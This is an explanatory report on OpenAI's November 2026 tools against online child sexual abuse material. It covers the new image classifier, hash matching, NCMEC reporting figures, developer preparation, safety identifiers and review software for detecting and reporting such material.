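# OpenAI's November 2026 tools against online child sexual abuse

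## What OpenAI announced and how abuse material is found and reported

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a set of tools against online child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images, videos and other records that depict the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, describes the tools as building on the company's earlier work to detect, block and report such material.

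OpenAI's main release is an image classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to be CSAM, which vetted organizations can use for free. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company considers it the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated. OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the model was built and tested and where it fails. In ChatGPT, people who try to find abuse material now get a warning and lose access for 24 hours. A new guide for developers explains what they can do about CSAM in their own products. Child-safety units in police forces can get software for working through long chat logs and the records that companies hand over under legal process. OpenAI also joined Lantern, a programme for companies to share signals about offending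 accounts, run by an industry association called the Tech Coalition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how to respond when someone discloses sexual abuse to an AI system.

Most of these measures rely on a reporting system much older than generative AI. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. It takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public and passes them to the police. The effect of a new detection tool therefore depends a good deal on how NCMEC and the police handle the reports.

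### Known, new and AI-generated material

Some CSAM circulates for decades. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material NCMEC receives. Hotlines and police forces keep lists of such images. Novel CSAM is material that none of them has identified yet, so it is not on any list. It may be recent and show a child who is still in danger, so NCMEC tries to keep its analysts focused on newer imagery.

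AI-generated CSAM is material made or altered with a generative model. The term covers both wholly invented scenes and altered pictures of real children, such as the fakes that pupils make of classmates with "nudify" apps. Every such image is novel when it first appears.

Much AI-generated CSAM has real victims, even when no camera recorded any abuse. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of the cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Offenders also rework old abuse images into new ones of the same victims. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, and the offender made an explicit fake instead and used it for blackmail. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs a hotline that finds CSAM and gets it removed. Its *Hundreds of kids say their images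 have been turned into AI-abuse* describes under-18s who found nude or sexual images of themselves that they say someone had faked or manipulated.

An image that depicts no real person needs a different argument. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the policy paper that the company calls its Child Safety Blueprint, points to the strain that synthetic imagery puts on investigators. A detective who cannot tell a realistic fake from a photograph may spend days looking for a child who does not exist instead of one who does. This harm is indirect and the paper does not quantify it, but the argument does not depend on how such images affect the people who view them.

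### The path of one image

When someone uploads a picture to a small image-editing service with the usual protections, the service's software first does a check called hash matching. It computes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. For pictures, the software usually uses perceptual hashing, which bases the fingerprint on how the image looks. OpenAI's new guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, explains that a resized or compressed copy can then still match. The service needs both hashing software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of known hashes to compare against, and not every supplier offers both.

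NCMEC keeps one of the main hash lists. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The hashes act as fingerprints, so nobody has to send the companies the actual files. The method suits this material because the same files are often shared repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images companies sent NCMEC in 2025, only 13.9 million were unique, and of the 26.3 million videos, only 7.3 million were.

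A match is good evidence because people have already examined the original image. But hash matching can only find copies of known images. Someone has to find an image and judge it to be abuse material before its fingerprint goes on a list, so a new picture matches nothing, however obvious its content. Better fingerprints would not change that, because nobody has reviewed the new picture yet.

If our picture has no match, it goes on to a classifier. This model has learned from examples and estimates from the content of the image how likely it is to be CSAM, even if nobody has seen the image before. Its output is a score. Four terms come up whenever people discuss how well such a model works:

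- The *threshold* is the score above which the software flags an image.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are in fact CSAM.
- *Recall* is the share of all CSAM images that the classifier flags.
- The *base rate* is the share of CSAM among all the images checked.

A lower threshold catches more abuse images but usually more innocent ones too. The choice of threshold determines who bears the burden of mistakes, and Amazon's recent practice shows how a poor choice can burden the people who handle the reports. Amazon scanned its AI training data for known CSAM by hash matching, where the threshold is how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon deliberately set it to be over-inclusive and that a high percentage of the hits were false. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-generated CSAM at Stanford, recounts in *Letter to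 NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the resulting 380,000 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 included neither the files nor their hashes. She infers from the volume that no human checked the reports first.

On our editing service, a trained reviewer looks at the flagged picture, decides whether it is CSAM and records the decision. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes the new classifier's score as a guide for human reviewers, and OpenAI approves only organizations that can review flagged images and report them. Small firms have often lacked the software for this review. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools, offers a free review system called Coop, and OpenAI connected its classifier to Coop at launch, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

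Once the reviewer confirms the image, the service reports it to the CyberTipline, as US law requires of companies that become aware of such material. The report ideally includes the file, account details and some indication of the user's location. NCMEC's analysts label the image with the type of content and the child's estimated age range, and NCMEC's systems then recognize it automatically if another company reports it. After the further reviews, its hash can be added to the shared list. Hash matching may then catch an image that only a classifier could have caught a few weeks earlier.

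NCMEC then works out which police force should receive the report. This is often a foreign one, because 77 percent of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC has law enforcement partners in 170 countries and territories. Inside the US, the reports go to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces and to other local, state and federal agencies. NCMEC singled out over 53,000 of the 2025 reports because they were urgent or a child seemed to be in immediate danger.

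### How much gets reported

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files attached. About 1.5 million of the reports, or 7 percent, had some connection to generative AI. But Amazon submitted 1.1 million of those, and they gave the police nothing to act on. Without Amazon's reports, the AI-related share is closer to 2 percent.

Even so, AI-related reports to NCMEC rose steeply, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is consistent with the total minus Amazon's 1.1 million reports. NCMEC sorts the 2025 reports as follows.

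| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users who applied AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
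| A link to AI, but too little information to say which | more than 200,000 |

About half of the reports, then, do not show what the AI did. The size of the last group is also unsettled. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, put it at more than 133,000. Only the second row directly concerns people who made or held AI-generated abuse images. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that these are counts of tips, which do not correspond to separate victims or images.

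Readers have already mistaken AI-related reports for reports of AI-generated images. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and supporters of a Senate bill cited the article. That number included the 380,000 reports from Amazon, which later told Bloomberg that none of them involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn calculates that at least 78 percent of the 485,000 reports contained no AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's own labelling is a better guide to the number of AI-generated images. Its staff marked more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025.

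The IWF, the British hotline, counts images, and its numbers are far smaller than NCMEC's. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 AI-generated abuse images for the first half of 2026, against 4,512 for the whole of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex. The IWF highlighted images of children under two and used the figures to urge the European Union to act. The figures cover only images that one hotline found, so they are not comparable to NCMEC's totals.

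OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have risen faster than either. The company made 947 in the first half of 2024, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI says it made 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026, an increase of about 69 percent in a year.

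The 69 percent increase in reports does not show that abuse rose by the same amount. OpenAI may file several reports on one user or image, and its count includes the supplementary reports it sends in the worst cases. It reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads. Its range of products also changes, and the 2025 figure predates its video app Sora, which came out that September. More users, more ways to upload a picture or a more sensitive detector would each raise the number of reports even if no individual user's behaviour changed.

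The same goes for the national totals. More than 2,000 companies are registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 submitted anything in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the reports. A change in the law can affect the figures more than any change in crime. Online platforms made 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023. In 2024 a US statute, the REPORT Act, made such reports compulsory, and in 2025 platforms made 105,877. NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the Act and considers the new figure closer to the truth.

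Hotline figures measure detection and reporting, and the amount of abuse behind them is unknown. ROOST says of the new classifier that reports may rise as more organizations get better tools, even if the underlying volume does not. This makes it hard to judge OpenAI's tools by the yearly totals, which should rise if the classifier spreads and works well but would also rise if abuse were getting worse.

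### OpenAI's earlier measures

In April 2024, OpenAI and other AI companies signed the Safety by Design commitments, which the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human organized. Thorn builds tools for detecting child abuse material. The companies agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data, check models for child-safety risks before release, and maintain the protections afterwards.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), published in September, describes the company's practice more fully. OpenAI wrote that it removed abuse material from training data so that its models would not learn to produce it. It checked uploads against hashes from its own child-safety team and from Thorn's library, and ran Thorn's classifier to detect possible novel CSAM. Its human experts looked at content only after a classifier had flagged it. OpenAI banned users who uploaded or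 requested CSAM and reported them to NCMEC. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), which OpenAI published a month later, also mentions blocklists from the IWF. OpenAI was thus relying on another organization's classifier for novel images in 2025, before it began to supply one in November 2026.

In the September account, OpenAI also described the misuse it had seen. Some users uploaded CSAM and asked for descriptions of it. Others tried to draw the model into sexual role-play or fiction about minors, and some came back with new accounts after a ban. OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof". It also said that possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States, with no exception for companies testing their own safeguards, so it cannot lawfully test its models with such material, even if the material is simulated. The prohibition protects children,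 but it leaves the companies, and everyone who has to rely on their statements, with less evidence about how well the safeguards work.

The Child Safety Blueprint, which OpenAI presented on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, has three aims. The first is to change the law. OpenAI wants every US state to outlaw AI-generated and digitally altered CSAM explicitly, to make attempts punishable even when a safeguard blocks the output, and to protect companies that detect, report or test in good faith. By August 2025, 45 states had enacted laws on such material, according to the organization Enough Abuse. The second aim is better reports, in which companies tell NCMEC who did what, where and when, state whether the material appears to be AI-generated, and group the files from one offender. The third is to build safeguards into AI systems, so that models refuse prohibited requests,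 companies detect repeated attempts and hinder the people who make them, and humans review the serious cases.

The November tools follow the second and third aims fairly closely. The classifier's signal for AI-generated material supports the kind of labelling that OpenAI recommended in April, and the ChatGPT warnings are one of the obstacles. The legal changes are up to legislators, and the rest is voluntary. In the Blueprint's foreword, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, wrote that any voluntary framework's strength depends on how specific its commitments are and whether the industry will accept being held to them.

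## How a developer prepares a product before abuse occurs

The editing service in the last section could report the abusive picture because it already had a trained reviewer, a way to file reports with NCMEC and a record of who had uploaded what. OpenAI's guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, is a checklist for this kind of preparation, mainly for companies whose products send requests to OpenAI's models. The Tech Coalition, Thorn, NCMEC and the IWF contributed to it, according to Newsroom America, and all four supply services that the guide recommends. This overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few suppliers, but it matters to developers choosing a tool, because Thorn's product Safer is listed first among both hash-matching tools and classifiers.

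OpenAI holds all developers, including those whose products are not meant for children, responsible for making sure their users obey the law. It asks them to think early about several kinds of misuse, including grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them), sexual extortion and trafficking, although the checklist covers only CSAM. The checklist is advice, but OpenAI bans developers from its models if they fail to address a persistent pattern of abuse. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it notifies developers when their users try to generate or upload CSAM and lets them fix the problem by banning the user.

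### The first steps

The developer first prohibits child sexual exploitation in its terms of service. CSAM is already illegal, but a platform also has to deal with conduct that is not a crime everywhere, such as sexual comments under a picture of a child. A written rule helps moderators handle such conduct consistently and lets them close an account without first working out whether the user broke a law.

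Users also need a visible way to report what they see. Detection software scans files, so it may miss behavior that a user notices, such as an adult who keeps asking a child for photos. OpenAI wants these reports to go to a monitored queue with enough information for a decision. A moderator can't check a complaint that an account is "creepy" if it doesn't include a link to the account. Leaving reports unread is arguably worse, because the company was warned and did nothing.

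The developer then links every upload to a user. Without this link, the developer can delete a confirmed abuse image but cannot ban the uploader or name a suspect in its report to NCMEC.

A product with no detection depends entirely on its users' complaints, and people who trade abuse material with each other have no reason to complain. Detection starts with hash matching for known material. Small companies have two fairly easy options: the IWF offers them a hash-matching tool called *Image Intercept*, and the Tech Coalition can sublicense Microsoft's PhotoDNA to eligible companies. For novel CSAM, the August 2026 text of the guide names classifiers from Thorn and Google, and OpenAI's own has since become a third option. Google's classifier sorts images by how urgently someone should review them. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), an account of a two-day event for engineers from member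 companies, describes a version that works on embeddings, or numerical representations of images. The developer computes these itself, so it does not have to send Google the picture. Six companies tried this version at the event, and all got it to work.

OpenAI also has a free Moderation API, which scores text and images for harmful content. Its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so an editing app that relied on the API alone would have no specific check for CSAM in images. OpenAI warns that the service is no substitute for dedicated tools, but a developer could easily mistake it for CSAM detection.

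At the Tech Coalition's event, 11 companies worked with the Moderation API and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and that checks content against a policy the company writes. The faster Moderation API is meant to filter everything and send the riskier material to gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slower. Tech Coalition reports that the model was good at turning long policy documents into working instructions, but needs more work to follow the context of interleaved messages. This is a weakness for detecting grooming in text, where each message may look harmless by itself.

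Before detection finds anything, the company needs a written plan. It should settle who reviews a flagged file, whom they call in an urgent case, what happens to the account and who makes that decision. The company also registers with NCMEC or a local hotline in advance and keeps records so that it can answer the police. Without a plan, the engineer on call may delete a flagged picture in disgust, and details that could identify the child or the uploader may be lost with it.

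Finally, the developer trains its reviewers, support staff and on-call staff. OpenAI wants all of them to know the limits of the automated systems. Untrained staff may treat a high score as proof and accuse an innocent parent, or take a low score to mean nothing is wrong and dismiss a user's report.

### Safety identifiers

An app that uses OpenAI's models normally sends all its requests through one company account, so even if ten thousand people use the app, they look like a single customer to OpenAI. If one of them tries to make abuse images, OpenAI can see a problem with the company's account but may be unable to tell which user is responsible.

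A safety identifier is a string of characters that stands for one user, and the developer sends it with each of that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers to use a unique string for each user and to hash the username or email address first, so that OpenAI receives no identifying information. Unlike the perceptual hash of a picture, a cryptographic hash of an email address looks random and changes completely if a single letter of the address changes. The same address always gives the same string, so OpenAI can see that forty requests came from one user without knowing who that user is. The developer keeps the table that links strings to accounts.

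Each user's string has to be unique and stay the same across requests. If a developer sends one string for all its users, OpenAI cannot tell them apart, and blocking that string would shut out everyone. If the developer generates a new string for every request, nobody can see a pattern across one user's requests.

Hashing email addresses also gives users only limited privacy, because anyone who has a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. A random ID avoids this problem, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* suggests one as an option. Vercel's gateway passes developers' requests to AI companies, and Vercel describes identifiers as a way to tell OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta which user a request belongs to.

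In the August text of the guide, OpenAI told developers to send the identifier for image requests in a field called "user". According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, that field is now deprecated, and the newer "safety_identifier" field works for image requests too, with a limit of 128 characters. That is enough for a hash from the common SHA-256 method, which is usually written as 64 characters. Identifiers do not carry over from one OpenAI interface or session to another, so the developer has to send the same string each time.

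OpenAI may first delay the model's answer to a user while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it blocks the user's identifier from its models completely, and at present it cannot unblock one. It asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening a new account. An organization whose requests repeatedly cross OpenAI's risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, the organization loses access to the model. Identifiers are meant to let OpenAI act against the individual user before that happens, although repeated violations can still lead OpenAI to cut off the whole organization.

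It is less clear how much of this applies to CSAM. OpenAI mentions only suspicious biology and chemistry requests as current grounds for restricting or blocking an identifier. For CSAM, it has described the older procedure, in which it tells the developer, who then bans the user. An identifier is still useful because the developer can use it to find the account, but the developer can't count on OpenAI to block the offender automatically.

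OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. For visitors who have not logged in, a developer can send a session ID instead, but the same visitor may then look like a new person the next day, which is one reason to require an account. OpenAI generally advises making users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces the risk further. These requirements reduce honest users' privacy and probably drive away some customers.

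### What can wait

OpenAI tells developers not to wait until they have every tool, and marks some measures as ones to add "when you are ready to do more".

| Stage | From the start | When ready to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Rules, user reports, safety identifiers | Blocking keywords and web addresses, warning users, directing children to removal services, emergency referrals |
| Detect | Hash matching, classifiers, bans on repeat offenders | No separate list |
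| Respond | NCMEC registration, records, response plan, trusted reporters, training, moderation tools | Well-being programme for reviewers, specialist support |

A developer can reasonably postpone keyword blocking. A word list needs constant upkeep, misses terms that are not on it and blocks innocent people, such as a survivor looking for help. Starting has become easier, though, because Safer by Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources* (2020) offers approved platforms a free collection of more than 37,000 terms in several languages, for products with messaging, search or text prompts. Warnings can also wait, since they do little good until the product can recognize the behaviour that should trigger them.

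Trusted reporters are organizations such as the IWF whose notices a developer treats as expert. OpenAI lists them among the first measures, but only as something to consider. Setting up a channel for them requires little more than a dedicated address and someone to read the messages. Without that channel, a hotline's notice about an abuse image may wait in the general support queue.

Emergency referrals belong in the response plan from the first day, though the table leaves them until the product matures. If a company learns that a child is in imminent danger, it should contact the emergency services and tell the child how to reach them. A company can write this procedure down in a few minutes, so it has no reason to wait.

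Other measures depend on the product. OpenAI identifies livestreaming, image generation or editing, file storage and private connections between users as features that raise the risk. A livestream has no finished file to check against a hash list before people see it. File storage lets people keep and share collections, and in private channels no other user is present to report what happens. Image editing can turn an ordinary photo of a real child into an abuse image. Tech Coalition's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* points out that chat and voice features bring different risks, because offenders can use them for grooming or to impersonate someone the child trusts.

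For such products, OpenAI recommends using several kinds of detection together, limiting how fast one user can send requests, testing regularly, and assessing risk before launch and again whenever a risky feature changes. The risk assessment applies to small developers too, because it has to happen before launch. But they could easily take these recommendations for big-company measures, because the guide puts them at the end, under the heading "Scale safeguards".

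Startups and small and midsize platforms can get help with all this from Pathways, the Tech Coalition's free programme. It provides guidance and practical resources, including material for companies that build generative models, and companies obtain the PhotoDNA sublicense through it. The Tech Coalition's *Addressing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse* also has a quick check of five questions, on whether a company has published child-safety standards, assessed its training data, tested its models for misuse, set up escalation for harmful outputs and published safety reports. Companies that want more help can consider Elevate, which provides tailored consulting, or full membership. Stability AI, which makes image generators, joined Pathways in 2025 and later became a member.

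OpenAI describes its recommendations as "a starting point, not legal advice or a universal standard of care". A standard of care is the level of caution that the law expects from a reasonable person or company. A developer who follows every recommendation therefore cannot assume that a court or regulator will be satisfied, and local law may be stricter. The IWF reports in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that Ofcom, the British regulator, has extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, so a developer with British users may be legally required to take steps that OpenAI only asks it to consider.

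### A company of three

Suppose three people are about to launch an app that uses one of OpenAI's image models to edit photos according to written instructions. OpenAI gives no timetable, so the schedule here is one interpretation of its priorities.

In the first week, the developer takes the steps that need little work and those that cannot be done retroactively. They write the rules, require a login, record which account uploaded each picture and send a safety identifier with every edit. If they leave the records until the second month, the first month's uploads may stay anonymous permanently. They add a report button and decide who reads the reports. They register with NCMEC and write a one-page plan that names a reviewer, a deputy and the emergency contacts. Because their product edits images, they also take an afternoon to do the risk assessment. It might lead them to drop a public gallery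 or private messaging from the first version, which is much easier before anyone uses those features. They apply immediately to Pathways and for a hash-matching service, since approval may take time.

During the first quarter they turn on detection, starting with hash matching, because a match needs less judgement than a classifier's score and the three of them have little time. Next they set up a review tool, such as ROOST's free Coop, and only then a classifier. If users upload 5,000 pictures a day and the classifier flags one in 500, one of the three has to look at ten pictures a day, any of which may show the abuse of a child. If they had switched the classifier on in the first week, flagged pictures would have piled up with nobody trained to assess them.

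OpenAI leaves a well-being programme for reviewers until later, but in a company this small the reviewer is probably a founder, and there may be nobody to take over. At the least, the three should agree on how to share the work and use a tool that limits how much of each picture they see. They also need to test the whole process, and they cannot lawfully use abuse material to do it. They could put the hash of a harmless picture on a private test list, upload the picture and check that it reaches the reviewer with the right account attached.

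As the app grows, the company adds the measures that need staff or a lot of data. It blocks keywords in the editing instructions, limits repeated attempts, warns users and measures how often its reviewers agree with the classifier. It checks the edited pictures as well as the uploads, because a user can turn an innocent photo into an abusive one. I would move the check on edited pictures and the limits on repeated attempts into the first quarter if the model's own safeguards proved weak.

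### When a user discloses abuse

Some users are victims rather than possible offenders, and they may tell a chatbot about the abuse. In 2025 Thorn surveyed more than 1,000 American minors aged 9 to 17. *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* reports that 67 percent of them had used an AI chatbot or companion. Among those who had had an online sexual interaction, 15 percent had asked a chatbot for advice afterwards. Safer by Thorn's *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026) reports that about one in four had had such an interaction, so the 15 percent amounts to perhaps 40 children. That is too few for a precise estimate, but it shows that some children do ask chatbots for advice after these interactions.

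Adults do this too. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) reports that British support services have heard from survivors of organised abuse who say ChatGPT referred them. Some had struggled for decades to talk about what happened.

Under OpenAI's guide, a company should direct a child to a removal service if the child reports that sexual images of them are on its platform. NCMEC runs one called Take It Down. The IWF and the children's charity NSPCC run another for British children, Report Remove, which gets images taken down if they are illegal. Beyond its advice on imminent danger, the guide has little on what to do when a child describes abuse that involves no images, or none on that platform.

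The guidance that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned from the Tech Coalition should fill this gap. Little about it is public so far. Newsroom America mentions it but doesn't name its authors or any of its recommendations. It is unclear whether the Tech Coalition has published the guidance or plans to limit it to members, as it does with some other resources. If it stays private, the small developers who most need it may never see it.

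In brief public guidance, Safer by Thorn suggests that AI systems should recognize a possible disclosure, respond without blame, offer safe immediate steps and direct the person to human support they can trust. Human support matters because, as Thorn warns in its *Youth perspectives survey 2025*, a chatbot may be the only place where a child ever mentions the abuse.

Recognizing a disclosure is probably the hardest part. A child who describes abuse may use many of the same words as someone looking for abuse material. If a keyword filter treats them alike, the child gets a warning meant for offenders and perhaps a locked account, and may not try to tell anyone again. A developer should test its filters on invented, non-graphic disclosures before turning them on. The company of three would face this problem as soon as it added a chat assistant to its app. None of them will be reading the chats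 overnight, so the assistant's reply has to include a hotline available where the child lives.

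## How the image classifier works and how an organization runs it

The three-person company in the last section turned on a classifier only after it had hash matching and a review tool. That order makes sense because the classifier only produces scores, and a person has to decide what a picture shows.

### How OpenAI built the classifier

To train a classifier, a company needs many labelled examples of what it should detect. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so obtaining those examples is first of all a legal problem. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases. Three of the five authors had publicly called for such model cards before, and one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected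 the classifier to its own review software. They therefore had reasons to welcome the card, but they also criticize the model's weaknesses in some detail.

Unlike invented examples, data from real cases shows what offenders actually share. But each case exists because somebody noticed the material and reported it, so the kinds of image that people and older tools overlook may be rarer in the data than they are online.

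OpenAI's model card (2026) covers the classifier's architecture, definitions, data handling and composition, removal of duplicates, and training. According to AiSeek's news summary, *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), the model examines a picture's visual characteristics and assigns it a score. Models of this kind usually turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then turn the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. Similar pictures have embeddings that lie close together.

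During training, software compares each score with the correct label and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the score the model gave to the right answer. If the model gives an abuse image 0.9, the error is about 0.11. If it gives the same image 0.1, the error is 2.3, about twenty times as much, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

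The definitions matter because a classifier learns whichever definition of CSAM was used to label its training images. Some pictures sexualize or exploit a child without meeting the legal definition, and NCMEC keeps a separate hash list for exploitative content. A classifier trained to count such pictures as CSAM would flag more of them than one trained to exclude them, and neither would be malfunctioning. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform quite differently. A platform that switches classifiers therefore can't simply keep its old threshold.

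Duplicates are a particular problem with this material because offenders share the same files so often. If copies of one picture are in both the training data and the test data, the model may do well on the test by recognizing that picture, which reveals little about how it would handle a new one. Exact copies are fairly easy to remove, but pictures from the same series are harder because they are different files that may show the same child in the same room.

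OpenAI describes additional internal signals for severe subcategories of abuse. The word "internal" suggests that outside organizations do not receive them. If so, those organizations need another way to find the worst cases in their queues.

The card has no results for video, which OpenAI has not tested. Rodriguez and colleagues call its details about the training and test data basic. They also point out that the card groups children by US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance. A difference in results between two groups therefore does not show which visual features the model handles poorly.

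Almost no readers may lawfully see the test images, so OpenAI also can't publish them for others to rerun the test. Readers have to trust OpenAI's description of the images.

### What the two scores mean

The classifier gives each image two scores, one for suspected CSAM and one for suspected AI-generated CSAM. A high CSAM score means that the image resembles abuse images the model learned from, but it does not prove that the image is CSAM. The image may show an adult who looks young, or it may be a family's beach photo or a picture a parent took for a doctor. According to AiSeek, OpenAI warns that a score alone cannot establish whether an image is CSAM and that experts have to review it.

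A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of abuse only if someone has calibrated the scores for the platform in question. The actual share of abuse images among those scoring 0.8 depends heavily on how rare CSAM is among the platform's uploads.

The AI-generated score is even easier to misread. An image with a low score may still be AI-generated. A high score doesn't rule out the involvement of a real child, since many offenders alter photos of children they know. AiSeek describes the score as an aid in deciding which images to review first, but a platform that moved every high-scoring image to the back of the queue would sometimes delay help for a child who lives with the offender.

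This score may also become less reliable as image generators change. A classifier that OpenAI trained in 2026 may do worse on pictures from a generator released in 2027, and the platform would get no error message. Thorn advises AI companies to regularly test detection systems against the output of new models.

### Who can use it

ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, says the classifier is free for organizations of any size that apply and are approved. OpenAI's moderation guide also limits access to "approved organizations" but doesn't require them to have an existing relationship with OpenAI.

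An organization must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST says this is because the material is sensitive, and that other free tools for detecting novel CSAM have the same requirement. Vetting organizations probably also makes it harder for offenders to experiment with the classifier.

An organization must register with NCMEC as an electronic service provider before it can report through Coop, ROOST's free review software, according to ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*. OpenAI generally advises developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline, but ROOST mentions only NCMEC as a condition for the classifier. A small forum in Britain that reports to the IWF should therefore ask OpenAI whether reporting there is enough before it builds anything.

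An organization should also check whether local privacy law allows it to scan its users' pictures, because OpenAI's approval would not protect it if it broke that law. Safer by Thorn warns of a new legal gap in Europe that puts platforms' ability to detect CSAM at risk.

### Sending an image

The classifier's technical name is omni-moderation-csam-latest. A developer sends it an image in a standalone request. OpenAI's moderation service accepts image files up to 20 MB, so a platform with larger photos has to make smaller copies for the check. It should keep the originals in case it needs to report them.

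OpenAI does not offer the classifier for inline moderation, in which a developer requests a model's answer and its moderation scores together. A photo-editing app therefore has to check an upload and wait for the result before asking an image model to edit it. The app should also check the edited picture, which takes another request. Someone checking a large archive presumably has to send the pictures one by one too.

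OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM. This affects the order of the checks:

1. The platform compares the upload with its hash lists. If it finds a match, it sends the picture to its own reviewers and does not send it to OpenAI.
2. It sends pictures without a match to the classifier.
3. It holds any picture with a worrying score for a reviewer.
4. It runs its other checks, for violence or adult nudity, on the pictures that remain.

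The platform also needs a rule for failed requests. OpenAI warns that inline moderation may return an error instead of scores. The CSAM classifier could also fail, so a developer should hold each picture until its check succeeds. Otherwise, every picture uploaded during even a short outage would get through unchecked.

### Why the ordinary moderation model is the wrong tool

OpenAI's free Moderation API uses a different model with a similar name, omni-moderation-latest, which is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). This model needs no special approval, but OpenAI forbids developers from using it for suspected CSAM, even while they wait for access to the classifier.

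The model's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI's guide explains that if a developer sends an image alone, the model returns a score of 0 for text-only categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, an older version of the guide, includes a sample result for a still from a war film, with a score of about 0.00000016 for sexual content involving minors. The model had not checked the image for such content, as shown by a separate field that lists the types of input each score applies to and is empty for this category. A developer who saw only the score could mistake it for near certainty that the picture is harmless.

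The model does check images for sexual content in general, which may make the mistake worse. On a service that allows adult nudity, an abuse image could score high for sexual content and near zero for sexual content involving minors. Software that relied on those two scores would treat the image as permitted pornography.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it bans sending suspected CSAM to this model, but the risk that the model could wrongly clear an image is probably only part of the reason. Each additional system that receives the image may create another copy of illegal material. OpenAI vets the organizations that use the classifier, while any developer with an account can use the ordinary model.

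The ban applies to pictures that a person or a tool has already flagged as suspicious. A platform that checks all its uploads with the ordinary model will still sometimes send it CSAM without knowing, which is a good reason to run the CSAM classifier first.

### The software around the model

Most of the work of running a classifier is organizing the decisions based on its scores. Large platforms build their own systems for this, and Coop is the free alternative. ROOST, which acquired the underlying technology from a company called Cove, lists audit trails, reviewer wellness features and automatic routing among Coop's functions. A platform runs Coop on its own servers, so somebody has to maintain it. The classifier itself stays with OpenAI, so the platform still has to send pictures there for a score.

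Coop tests every submitted item against a set of rules, each of which can combine several conditions, according to ROOST's *User Guide*. It then either acts automatically or puts the item in a queue for human review. A platform might write one rule that sends any picture with a high CSAM score to an urgent queue, and another that sends a picture with a middling score there if the account has had a hash match before.

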